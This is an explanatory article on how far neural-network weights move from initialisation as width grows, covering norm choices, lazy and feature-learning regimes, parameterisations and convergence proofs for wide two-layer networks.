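# Distance from Initialisation and Network Width: How Far Trained Weights Move and What It Says About the Training Regime

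## What is distance from initialisation, and what should it be compared with?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start at random values, and training changes them in many small steps until the function fits a set of examples. The distance from initialisation is the straight-line distance between the parameters' initial and final values. It interests people who study very wide networks because a network that stays close enough to its starting point behaves almost like a linear model throughout training, and the theory of linear models is well developed. How close is close enough depends on the network, since a distance of 1 can be negligible in one and large in another.

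### The network and its training

The simplest useful case has one hidden layer:

$$f(x;\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is an input, a list of $d$ numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each of the $m$ hidden units, or neurons, computes a weighted sum of the input using its own weight vector $w_j$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to that sum. It then adds the result, weighted by $a_j$, to the output. A common choice of $\phi$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The number $m$ is the width. The list $\theta$ contains all the weights, and its length is $p=m(d+1)$ if we leave out the constant offsets known as biases. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, a network with 1,000 hidden units has 785,000 weights. Deeper networks have several hidden layers, with an $m$ by $m$ weight matrix between each consecutive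 pair, so $p$ grows roughly as $m^2$.

Initialisation draws each weight independently from a distribution centred on zero. Gradient descent then shifts the parameters a little at each step in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss, which measures the misfit on the $n$ training examples: $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of examples at each step. Training error is the share of the $n$ examples that the network classifies wrongly. A wide network usually has more parameters than it needs to fit the data (overparameterisation), so many settings of $\theta$ give zero training error, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on where it started.

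### Ways of measuring the displacement

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, take the distance over every weight matrix $W_l$ and bias vector $b_l$ in the network:

$$D=\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_l \|W_l(T)-W_l(0)\|_F^2+\|b_l(T)-b_l(0)\|_2^2}.$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $D^2$ is therefore the sum of the squared distances moved by each layer, or by each neuron. If each of $m$ neurons moves by $\delta$, the total distance is $\sqrt{m}\,\delta$, so 10,000 neurons that each move by 0.01 produce a distance of 1. A report that "the weights hardly move" may refer to single neurons or to all the weights together, and the two distances can scale differently as the network widens.

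Dividing the distance by the size of the starting weights gives the relative distance, which for a single layer is $\|W_l(T)-W_l(0)\|_F/\|W_l(0)\|_F$. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reports this ratio for each layer at the end of training. The theorem in *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) concerns the ratio's largest value during training, which can exceed the final value if the weights move away from their starting point and then back towards it. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) restricts the ratio to the active rows of each layer's matrix, where a row contains the incoming weights of one neuron.

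The spectral norm offers a different view of the same displacement. It is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector,

$$\|A\|_{\mathrm{spec}}=\max_{v\neq 0}\frac{\|Av\|_2}{\|v\|_2},$$

and it never exceeds the Frobenius norm. The two coincide when the matrix has rank one, meaning that it responds to a single input direction and ignores the rest. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) lists a Frobenius and a spectral distance from initialisation side by side, both with a division by $\sqrt{n}$. That convention can mislead: the reported figure falls as the training set grows even if the weights travel equally far.

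All of these measures compare only the initial and final weights. *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) calculates the length of the path the parameters take during training, using the Fisher information, which weights a parameter change by its effect on the network's predictions. As width goes to infinity, the relative Frobenius change vanishes but the path length stays finite and positive, so whether the parameters change in this limit depends on the measure.

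### The size of a random starting point

An $m$ by $m$ weight matrix between two hidden layers is usually initialised with entries of mean zero and variance $1/m$. Each of the $m^2$ entries adds $1/m$ on average to the sum of squares, so the sum is about $m$ and the Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt{m}$.

Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, states the Bai–Yin law, which implies that the spectral norm of an $m$ by $m$ matrix of independent standard normal entries, divided by $2\sqrt{m}$, tends to 1 as $m$ grows. For a matrix with $R$ rows and $C$ columns, the spectral norm is close to $\sqrt{R}+\sqrt{C}$. Dividing every entry of the square matrix by $\sqrt{m}$ brings the variance to $1/m$ and the spectral norm to about 2, whatever the width. The Frobenius norm of the scaled matrix still grows with width, from roughly 10 at $m=100$ to roughly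 100 at $m=10{,}000$.

If a second starting matrix is drawn independently of the first, the entries of their difference have variance $2/m$, so the two matrices lie about $\sqrt{2m}$ apart, or 1.41 times the starting norm. Each lies one starting norm from the all-zero matrix. Both distances grow as $\sqrt{m}$, which is why Nagarajan and Kolter object to complexity measures that measure distance from zero. Such measures grow with width even in an untrained network. At a width where independent starts lie 141 units apart, a trained network that lies 5 units from its own start has stayed very close to it by comparison. If the distance from initialisation stays constant with width, as theirs roughly did, then the distance relative to the starting norm falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

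Two details can spoil this comparison: the notation for the starting distribution and the scaling of the first layer. Nagarajan and Kolter write the distribution as a normal with $1/\sqrt{m}$ in its second slot, where many authors put the variance. Their Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{m}$ is correct only if that entry is the standard deviation; if it were the variance, the norm would scale as $m^{3/4}$. The first layer's matrix is $m$ by $d$, with $d$ fixed. If its entries have variance $1/d$, its norm grows as $\sqrt{m}$. Under the Xavier rule, which sets the variance in proportion to $1/(d+m)$, the norm levels off at a multiple of $\sqrt{d}$ as $m$ grows. The output layer's norm stays roughly constant in both cases. A one-hidden-layer network with Xavier initialisation therefore has a starting norm that barely depends on width, so its relative distance has no built-in tendency to fall as width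 increases.

The choice of norm matters more than either of these. Suppose training adds a rank-one change of norm 1 to the square matrix above. At $m=10{,}000$ the relative change is 1% in Frobenius norm and 50% in spectral norm. The spectral norm is the better guide to the effect on the signal. The random matrix roughly preserves the length of a typical input vector. When the rank-one change lines up with that input, it adds a vector of about the same length to the output, even though the weights have moved only 1% in Frobenius norm.

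Real updates do have low stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm over the squared spectral norm and counts roughly how many directions a matrix acts on. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) computed gradient updates for networks of width 300 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Their stable rank stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, even for large batches. The paper also trained networks of widths 16 to 4,096 to near-zero loss on 200 pictures of aeroplanes and cars. Under the maximal-update scaling rule, defined below, the ratio of the middle matrix's change to its initial value stayed constant across widths in spectral norm but shrank with width in Frobenius norm. The task was tiny, but the effect comes from matrix arithmetic and does not depend on the pictures.

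### Lazy training and feature learning

Any smooth network has a first-order expansion around its starting parameters:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the parameters but nonlinear in $x$. The displacement $\theta-\theta_0$ appears in it directly, but a short distance does not by itself prove that the expansion holds.

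Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the regime its name. They imagine two training runs from the same start, one with the network and one with its linear expansion. The runs always agree at first. Training is lazy if they still agree when the algorithm stops. For squared loss they derive a sufficient condition, which in the present notation reads

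$$\kappa=\|y-f_0\|\;\frac{\|\nabla^2 f_0\|}{\|\nabla f_0\|^2}\ll 1,$$

where $y-f_0$ is the residual at the start (targets minus outputs on the training data), and $\nabla f_0$ and $\nabla^2 f_0$ are the first and second derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters.

$\kappa$ is the product of two factors. The first, $\|y-f_0\|/\|\nabla f_0\|$, is the least distance at which the linear model could remove the residual. The second, $\|\nabla^2 f_0\|/\|\nabla f_0\|$, is the relative change in the gradient per unit of distance. It is therefore natural to compare a displacement with the distance over which the network's gradients change appreciably. The norm of the initial weights is an easily computed but sometimes poor proxy for that distance. Increasing the width can make $\kappa$ small, but Chizat and colleagues show that multiplying the output of almost any model by a large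 constant does too, provided the output starts near zero.

The tangent kernel gives a second description of the same regime. For a network with one output it is

$$K_t(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_t),$$

which measures how strongly a step that corrects the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$. Over the training set it forms an $n$ by $n$ matrix. With squared loss and very small steps the residual $r_t$ obeys $dr_t/dt=-\eta K_t r_t$. If the kernel keeps its starting value $K_0$, the solution is a plain exponential decay, $r_t=e^{-\eta K_0t}r_0$, and one can work out the whole course of training in advance.

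In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the kernel and the hidden representations change substantially. For the hidden vector $h$, the list of $m$ numbers that a hidden layer computes from an input, Yang and colleagues define a substantial change as one of order $\sqrt{m}$. The length of $h$ is also of order $\sqrt{m}$, so a typical entry changes by an amount that does not shrink as the width grows. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that in the limit of infinite width, every scaling rule in the family they studied leads to exactly one of the two regimes, provided that training neither diverges nor stalls. The theorem assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU nonlinearity and a number of training steps that does not grow with width.

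At finite width, the boundary between the lazy and rich regimes is not sharp. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (µP) regimes*, describes a continuous scale on which the change in $h$ grows as $m^{r}$, with $r=0$ at the lazy end and $r=1/2$ at the rich end. Definitions of laziness are also still changing. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) defines laziness for a single layer with respect to a chosen subset of the earlier parameters, so one network can be lazy in some respects and not in others. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) challenges the usual view that lazy training involves no feature learning. Training is called lazy because individual weights converge to their starting values as width grows, but the paper constructs features from correlations between data points that still evolve during lazy training.

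### Four parameterisations

A parameterisation is a rule for how starting weights, output multipliers and learning rates scale with width. Four recur in the literature. The table gives each for the one-hidden-layer network, using Yang and Hu's exponents and omitting factors that depend only on the input dimension.

| Parameterisation | Output | Starting variance of $a_j$ | Starting variance of entries of $w_j$ | Learning rate |
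|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $\sum_j a_j\phi(w_j\cdot x)$ | $1/m$ | $1$ | $\eta$ (needs $\eta/m$ to stay stable as $m\to\infty$) |
| Neural-tangent | $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\phi(w_j\cdot x)$ | $1$ | $1$ | $\eta$ |
| Mean-field | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j a_j\phi(w_j\cdot x)$ | $1$ | $1$ | $\eta m$ |
| Maximal-update (μP) | $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\phi(\sqrt m\,w_j\cdot x)$ | $1/m$ | $1/m$ | $\eta$ |

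The standard parameterisation puts all the scaling into the random draw and is the default in common software. The neural-tangent version draws every weight at unit size and moves the factor $1/\sqrt m$ outside the weights, which also shrinks the gradients. The mean-field version averages over neurons and compensates with a learning rate proportional to width. The maximal-update version is designed to let every layer change as much as it can without the outputs blowing up. Yang and colleagues show that, in deeper networks, this amounts to keeping the spectral norm of each weight matrix, and of each update to it, proportional to the square root of the matrix's ratio of outputs to inputs.

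In the infinite-width limit, the first two rules lead to the lazy regime and the last two to feature learning. This does not necessarily hold for working networks. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), the standard parameterisation is still the dominant choice in practice, and networks that use it do learn features. The paper's explanation is that real networks have finite width and take larger steps than the limiting theory allows.

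An absolute distance from initialisation means little unless we know which numbers count as the parameters. Replacing $a_j$ by $\sqrt m\,a_j$ and $w_j$ by $\sqrt m\,w_j$ in the table's mean-field formula gives the maximal-update formula. The maximal-update weights are therefore the mean-field weights divided by $\sqrt m$, which is why their starting variance is $1/m$. With the learning rates shown, the two versions compute the same function at every step of training, but the distance is $\sqrt m$ times as large in the mean-field version, or 100 times as large at $m=10{,}000$. Their relative distances are equal, but going from the standard to the neural-tangent parametrisation rescales only some layers. This changes even the relative distance of the whole network, and only the relative distance of each layer stays the same.

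### When to stop

Distance also depends on the moment of measurement, and when networks of different widths train at different speeds, the choice of moment can reverse a trend. The smallest example has a single training example and a linear model. Write $r_0$ for the starting residual (taken as positive) and $g$ for the length of the gradient $\nabla_\theta f$. The closed-form solution of Lee and colleagues then reduces to

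$$D(t)=\frac{r_0}{g}\left(1-e^{-\eta g^2t}\right).$$

With $r_0=1$, the distances at $\eta t=0.1$ are about 0.10 for $g=1$ and 0.16 for $g=2$, so the model with the larger gradient has moved further. Once both models fit the example, the distances are 1 and 0.5. The model with the larger gradient has now moved half as far, because each unit of movement changes its output more.

Comparing networks after equal numbers of steps shows how far a training recipe moves them in a given budget, while comparing them at equal training error shows how far they have to move to fit the data. Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of steps, measuring the relative change after $2^{17}$ (131,072) steps on 128 handwritten digits. Nagarajan and Kolter instead trained on the MNIST handwritten digits until the network's output for the correct class exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99% of the data.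 This margin is stricter than the condition for zero training error, which requires only that the correct class have the highest output on each example.

Such strictness is needed because the weights may keep moving after training error reaches zero and stops being informative. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging outputs that are already correct. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a 50-layer network on pictures of clothing past the point of perfect training accuracy and tracked its path norm, a measure of weight size that does not depend on the starting point. The path norm kept rising with the optimiser Adam but slowly declined with SGD and momentum, while test error stayed on a comparable scale. Zhang and Louis advise comparing networks at matched predictions, for instance when each first reaches 100% training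 accuracy.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) describes a related problem with comparing models after the same number of training steps. Models that optimise faster have fit the data more closely by then, and the comparison reflects that difference. The paper instead stops training at a fixed value of the cross-entropy, which is less noisy than training error and still separates models after the error has reached zero.

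Training longer can also change the regime itself. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found experimentally that the tangent kernel changes more with longer training and larger learning rates. The same network, at a fixed width, can therefore be classified as lazy after a short run but not after a long one.

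## Why can a wide network fit its data while each weight barely moves?

Each hidden neuron contributes a little to a wide network's output, and gradient descent pushes all the contributions in the direction that reduces the error. If 5,000 neurons each add 0.0002, the output rises by 1, though each neuron has barely changed. In a wider network, each neuron moves less but more neurons move. With an output multiplier of $1/\sqrt m$ these two effects cancel, and the total distance from initialisation settles at a value that does not depend on width. A short calculation shows this for the network's linear expansion. Proving that the real network stays close to that expansion is harder, and the first proofs held only at enormous widths.

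### The tangent kernel of a two-layer network

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, analyse the network

$$f(x;W)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the ReLU and every input has length 1. They draw the entries of each $w_j$ from a standard normal distribution and set each $a_j$ to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Their main theorem concerns training the hidden weights $w_j$ alone. This is the neural-tangent parameterisation with a frozen output layer. Because a sum of $m$ terms with random signs has a typical size of $\sqrt m$, the multiplier keeps the starting output at order 1.

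Call a neuron active on $x$ if $w_j\cdot x>0$. The gradient of the output with respect to $w_j$ is $a_jx/\sqrt m$ for an active neuron and zero for an inactive one. Taking the inner product of the gradients at two inputs gives the tangent kernel:

$$K(x,x')=(x\cdot x')\times(\text{share of the } m \text{ neurons active on both inputs}).$$

The signs $a_j$ have dropped out because they enter squared. A share is an average over neurons, so it approaches a fixed value as $m$ grows. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give the limit in closed form:

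$$K_\infty(x,x')=\frac{(x\cdot x')\,\bigl(\pi-\arccos(x\cdot x')\bigr)}{2\pi}.$$

The limiting kernel equals 1/2 when the two inputs coincide, since half of the neurons are active on any given input, and 0 when they are perpendicular. It does not depend on the width. At finite width, the kernel matrix of the training set differs from its limit by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$.

### The shortest displacement that fits the data

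Let $\Delta$ be the displacement of all the trained weights, written as one long vector, and let $J$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the gradients of the $n$ training outputs at the start. The linearised network has outputs $f_0+J\Delta$, so it fits the data exactly when $J\Delta=r$, where $r$ is the starting residual. With more parameters than examples, many displacements satisfy this equation. One of them is

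$$\Delta^*=J^\top K^{-1}r,$$

because $K=JJ^\top$ and therefore $J\Delta^*=KK^{-1}r=r$. Any other solution has the form $\Delta^*+v$ with $Jv=0$. The extra piece $v$ is perpendicular to $\Delta^*$, since $\Delta^*\cdot v=(K^{-1}r)\cdot(Jv)=0$, so by Pythagoras it can only add length. $\Delta^*$ is therefore the shortest displacement that fits the data, and its squared length is

$$\|\Delta^*\|^2=r^\top K^{-1}JJ^\top K^{-1}r=r^\top K^{-1}r.$$

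Gradient descent on the linearised network with squared loss arrives at exactly this solution. Each step adds $\eta J^\top$ times the current residual, which is a combination of the rows of $J$ and so has no component along any $v$. Arora and colleagues add up the steps explicitly. After $k$ steps the residual is $(I-\eta K)^kr$, and the total displacement is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\eta J^\top(I-\eta K)^k r=J^\top K^{-1}r.$$

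The sum converges if the learning rate is small enough and $K$ is invertible. Du and colleagues prove that $K_\infty$ is invertible when no two training inputs are parallel, a condition that most real datasets meet.

Neither $K_\infty$ nor the typical size of $r$ depends on $m$, so the total distance does not either. Each neuron's part of $\Delta^*$ contains a factor of $1/\sqrt m$ from the gradient, so its weights move by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$. The hidden weights start with a norm of about $\sqrt{dm}$, so the total distance relative to that norm also falls as $1/\sqrt m$.

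### A worked example

With one training input of length 1 in 10 dimensions, a starting residual of 1, and exactly half the neurons active on the input, $K=1/2$ and the distance is $\sqrt{1/K}=\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Each active neuron moves by $2/\sqrt m$, either along the input or against it, depending on the sign of $a_j$.

| | $m=100$ | $m=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 50 | 5,000 |
| Movement of each active neuron | 0.2 | 0.02 |
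| Total distance | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Norm of the starting hidden weights | 31.6 | 316 |
| Relative distance | 4.5% | 0.45% |

Training moves an active neuron's weights along the input if $a_j=+1$, so the neuron adds more to the output, and against the input if $a_j=-1$, so it subtracts less. Each active neuron therefore raises the output by $2/m$, and $m/2$ of them close the gap of 1. These small changes add up because they all have the same sign, whereas the neurons' contributions at initialisation had random signs and mostly cancelled.

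No training path can make the total distance vanish. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, point out that a network must move at least as far as its residual divided by the largest gradient length along its path. In the network above, the squared gradient length is the share of active neurons, which is at most 1. Removing a residual of 1 therefore requires a distance of at least 1 at any width, even if the network leaves its linear regime.

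### How the data set the distance

With several examples, the distance depends on how the residual lies relative to the eigenvectors of $K$, the directions that the matrix merely stretches or shrinks. If $v_i$ is an eigenvector of length 1 and $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue, then

$$r^\top K^{-1}r=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(v_i\cdot r)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The weights must move farther to fit residuals along eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with small eigenvalues. Suppose two inputs lie 10 degrees apart. The limiting kernel matrix has 0.5 on its diagonal and about 0.465 off it, so its eigenvalues are about 0.965 and 0.035. The weights move 1.44 if both outputs must rise by 1, but 7.56 if one must rise by 1 and the other must fall by 1, because the network then has to separate two inputs that activate almost the same neurons.

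Arora and colleagues computed these projections for pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while randomly assigned labels spread almost evenly over all of them. By the formula, the weights must therefore move farther to fit random labels. Fitting them also takes longer, because each step multiplies the residual along $v_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. For simple targets, the distance need not grow with the dataset. If the targets are a linear function $\beta\cdot x$ of the input, Arora and colleagues prove that $\sqrt{y^\top K_\infty^{-1}y}$ is at most $3\|\beta\|$ for any number of examples. Their bound on the trained network's test error is roughly $\sqrt{2y^\top K_\infty^{-1}y/n}$, which does not depend on width.

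### From the linear model to the real network

The derivation assumed that the same neurons stay active throughout training. In a ReLU network, a neuron switches on or off for a given input when $w_j\cdot x$ crosses zero, which changes its gradient. In the worked example, a neuron with $a_j=-1$ switches off if $w_j\cdot x$ started between 0 and $2/\sqrt m$. With normally distributed starting values, this happens to about 4 neurons in a network of 100 and 40 in a network of 10,000. More neurons switch in the wider network, but their share falls from 4% to 0.4%, and the kernel depends only on the share.

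Whether the network stays in the linear regime also depends on the size of the starting weights. If the hidden weights start at a tenth of their usual size and the residual is still 1, the kernel and the total distance of the linear solution are unchanged, because whether a neuron is active depends only on the sign of $w_j\cdot x$. But at $m=100$ about 24 neurons would now cross zero, and the relative distance would be 45% instead of 4.5%. In this comparison, only the relative distance reflects the departure from the linear regime.

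Du and colleagues turned the argument about switching neurons into a proof. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $K_\infty$ on the training set. Their theorem states that if $m$ exceeds a constant times $n^6/\lambda_0^4$, where the constant depends on the failure probability one accepts, then with infinitesimal steps

$$\|r_t\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0t}\|r_0\|^2.$$

The training error therefore goes to zero exponentially fast, even though the loss is neither smooth nor convex in the weights. Similar results hold for gradient descent with small finite steps and for training both layers together.

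The proof has two parts, each of which relies on the other:

1. Small movement keeps the kernel stable. If every neuron stays within a radius $R$ of its start, a neuron can switch on input $x_i$ only if $|w_j\cdot x_i|$ was below $R$ initially, which has a probability of at most $2R/\sqrt{2\pi}$. With $R$ equal to a small constant times $\lambda_0/n^2$, few enough neurons switch that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel stays above $\lambda_0/2$.
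2. A stable kernel keeps movement small. If the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$, the residual decays exponentially. The speed of each neuron is at most $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the length of the residual, so the total movement of a neuron is finite and at most of order $R'=\sqrt n\,\|r_0\|/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$.

The kernel stays stable if every neuron stays within $R$, and the neurons stay within $R'$ if the kernel is stable. A proof by contradiction establishes both properties. Let $R'$ be smaller than $R$, and suppose some neuron reaches distance $R$. Until the first moment this happens, every neuron is within $R$, so the kernel is stable and no neuron can have moved further than $R'$. This contradicts the assumption that one reached $R$, so both properties hold throughout training.

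The proof requires a wide network only to make $R'$, the bound on how far each neuron moves, smaller than $R$. Widening the network shrinks $R'$ but doesn't change $R$, which is of order $\lambda_0/n^2$. The starting residual has length of order $\sqrt n$, so $R'$ is of order $n/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$. This is smaller than $R$ when $\sqrt m$ exceeds order $n^3/\lambda_0^2$, and squaring gives the theorem's width requirement of order $n^6/\lambda_0^4$. $R'$ falls as $1/\sqrt m$, as in the linear calculation, and the largest movement of any neuron also fell with width in the paper's simulations.

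Adding up the per-neuron bounds gives a total distance of order $n/\lambda_0$, which is constant in width but usually far too large. Arora and colleagues obtained a sharper bound by comparing the real run step by step with the linearised one. Writing $s$ for the standard deviation of the starting hidden weights, they prove that with high probability, at every step,

$$\|W_t-W_0\|_F\le\sqrt{y^\top K_\infty^{-1}y}+O\!\left(\frac{ns}{\lambda_0}\right)+\frac{\mathrm{poly}(n,1/\lambda_0)}{m^{1/4}s^{1/2}}.$$

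The leading term is the linear formula with the targets $y$ in place of the residual. The first correction is small if the starting weights, and therefore the starting outputs, are small. The second vanishes as the network widens, but only as $m^{-1/4}$. Making the starting weights smaller shrinks the first correction but enlarges the second, and the width the theorem requires grows as $1/s^2$. This agrees with the example above, in which smaller starting weights let more neurons cross zero.

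### Does gradient descent take the shortest path?

For the linear expansion it ends at the nearest solution. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, asked how much of this survives in nonlinear models trained with squared loss. Their answer depends on the smallest and largest singular values of $J$, written here as $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, whose squares are the extreme eigenvalues of $K$. They assume that the singular values stay between these two bounds in a ball around the starting point and that $J$ does not change too quickly inside the ball. For a small enough learning rate they then prove that

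$$\sigma_{\min}\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|+\|r_t\|\le\|r_0\|.$$

This inequality limits how far the weights can move from initialisation by how much the residual has fallen. Once the residual is zero, the distance is at most $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\min}$. The length of the whole path obeys the same bound, so the weights cannot move far away and then return. Every solution in the ball is at least $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$ from initialisation, so gradient descent ends at most $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ times as far away as the nearest solution.

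For the two inputs 10 degrees apart, the ratio is about 5.3, and the distances of 1.44 and 7.56 sit at the two ends of the range the bounds permit. Gradient descent on the linear model found the nearest solution in both cases, so the ratio reflects the looseness of the bounds rather than an actual detour. For a large dataset with a tiny smallest eigenvalue, the ratio can be huge, and the guarantee then barely constrains the route.

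Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also apply the theorem to networks with one hidden layer. If there are no more examples than input dimensions and the slope of the activation function is bounded away from zero, gradient descent fits the data from any starting point with any number of hidden neurons. The ReLU violates the slope condition, and most datasets have far more examples than input dimensions. Still, the result shows that either great width or favourable data can keep $J$ well-behaved.

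In one experiment, a small convolutional network was trained on MNIST digits with squared loss, and each run was repeated 20 times. With 500 examples, the relative distance each layer moved was close to a linear function of the remaining share of the residual until the residual had fallen to about 20% of its initial length. With 5,000 examples, the relation began to bend at about 40%. At the 20% mark, the output layer had moved by 25% of its starting norm with 500 examples and by 50% with 5,000. The trade-off between distance and residual appeared roughly as predicted. However, the runs used the optimiser Adam, which the theorem does not cover, and only one width, so they do not test the scaling with $m$.

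### Output scale can replace width

Every step so far has used the $1/\sqrt m$ multiplier, and Chizat and colleagues argue that this multiplier, rather than the number of neurons, causes laziness. Their theorem does not involve width and applies to any smooth model that outputs zero at the start. If the model's output is multiplied by a constant $c$, the distance the parameters travel shrinks as $1/c$ as $c$ grows, while the gap between them and the parameters of the linearised run shrinks as $1/c^2$. The gap therefore shrinks even as a fraction of the distance travelled.

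In the worked example, multiplying the output of the 100-neuron network by 10 while keeping the residual at 1 makes the gradients ten times as long and raises $K$ from 0.5 to 50. Each active neuron then moves 0.02, the same distance as in the network with 10,000 neurons and no extra multiplier. The total distance is 0.14 in the rescaled small network and 1.41 in the wide one, so two networks can be about equally lazy by the measure of switching neurons while their absolute distances differ tenfold.

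For two-layer networks with a general output multiplier $c(m)$, smooth neurons and starting contributions that average to zero, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected value of their laziness criterion $\kappa$ by a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{m\,c(m)}.$$

With $c(m)=1/\sqrt m$, both terms fall as $1/\sqrt m$, and a wide enough network is lazy. With $c(m)=1/m$, the second term stays constant, and the network can keep learning features at any width. The distance also depends on such choices. *Initialization Matters* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds on it for linearised deep networks. These bounds fall with width under LeCun and He initialisation but level off under Xavier initialisation.

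Larger starting weights have a similar effect to a larger multiplier, as long as the starting output stays bounded. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on targets generated by a network with three neurons. With small starting weights, the trained neurons turned towards the three directions used to generate the data. With large starting weights, the network reached nearly zero training loss without finding those directions. Its weights moved only slightly, and in 100 dimensions it made larger errors on new data. Both networks fitted their training examples, so the regime can't be inferred from a good fit alone.

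### Small curvature keeps the kernel constant

Liu and colleagues argue that wide networks are nearly linear because the curvature of the output as a function of the weights shrinks with width, not because each weight hardly moves. The error of the linear expansion depends on the Euclidean length of the whole displacement, which does not shrink as the network widens.

The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, shows why. Take a two-layer network with a smooth activation function and, for simplicity, a single number $x$ as its input. Changing the weight of one neuron has no effect on the gradient of another, so $H$ has entries only on its diagonal:

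$$H_{jj}=\frac{a_j\,\phi''(w_jx)\,x^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which here is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The gradient also has $m$ entries of order $1/\sqrt m$, but its norm is of order 1 because their squares, each of order $1/m$, add up to order 1. The curvature therefore goes to zero as the width grows, while the size of the gradient stays of order 1.

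The error of the linear expansion is at most half the squared distance times the largest curvature between the initial and trained weights. If $x=1$, $\phi''$ never exceeds 1, and the squared distance is 2, then the error is at most $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.1 at $m=100$ and 0.01 at $m=10{,}000$. A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so for ReLU networks the share of neurons that switch on or off plays the role of curvature.

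Liu and colleagues extend the result to deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones. With a linear output layer and the neural-tangent parameterisation, the spectral norm of $H$ falls as $1/\sqrt m$ up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. This holds throughout a ball of any fixed radius around the initial weights, so a wide network stays nearly linear well beyond their immediate neighbourhood.

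Their counterexample shows that small weight movements do not guarantee a nearly linear network. Take a wide, nearly linear network with output $f$ and pass that output through a nonlinear function $g$. The new kernel at a single input is $g'(f)^2$ times the old one, so it changes whenever training changes $f$, however little each weight moves. Suppose $g$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training raises the final output from 0.5 to 0.9. The slope of $g$ falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the kernel falls to about 13% of its starting value. The same weight displacement leaves the kernel of the original network almost unchanged. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network can also destroy the near-linearity.

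Liu and colleagues present their account as an alternative to that of Chizat and colleagues. They object that multiplying a model's output by a large constant, when the output starts at zero, amounts to dividing the targets by that constant, whereas standard wide networks have starting outputs and residuals of order 1. This is an accurate description of standard wide networks, but it does not invalidate the criterion $\kappa$, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Chizat and colleagues' analysis of two-layer networks does not rely on rescaling.

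The two accounts are consistent once we include the distance the weights must move. If the multiplier is $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, the gradient and the curvature both shrink by a factor of $\sqrt m$, so the curvature relative to the gradient still falls as $1/\sqrt m$. But because the gradient is smaller, the weights must move $\sqrt m$ times as far to remove the same residual. The product of distance and relative curvature therefore no longer falls with width, and laziness is no longer guaranteed. Width reduces the relative curvature under both multipliers, but the multiplier determines whether the required distance grows fast enough to cancel that reduction.

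### How much width the proofs need

For 1,000 training examples, $n^6$ is $10^{18}$. No one could build a network with that many neurons, and dividing by $\lambda_0^4$ makes the required width even larger. Du and colleagues expected sharper probability estimates to reduce it, and later work lowered it in several ways.

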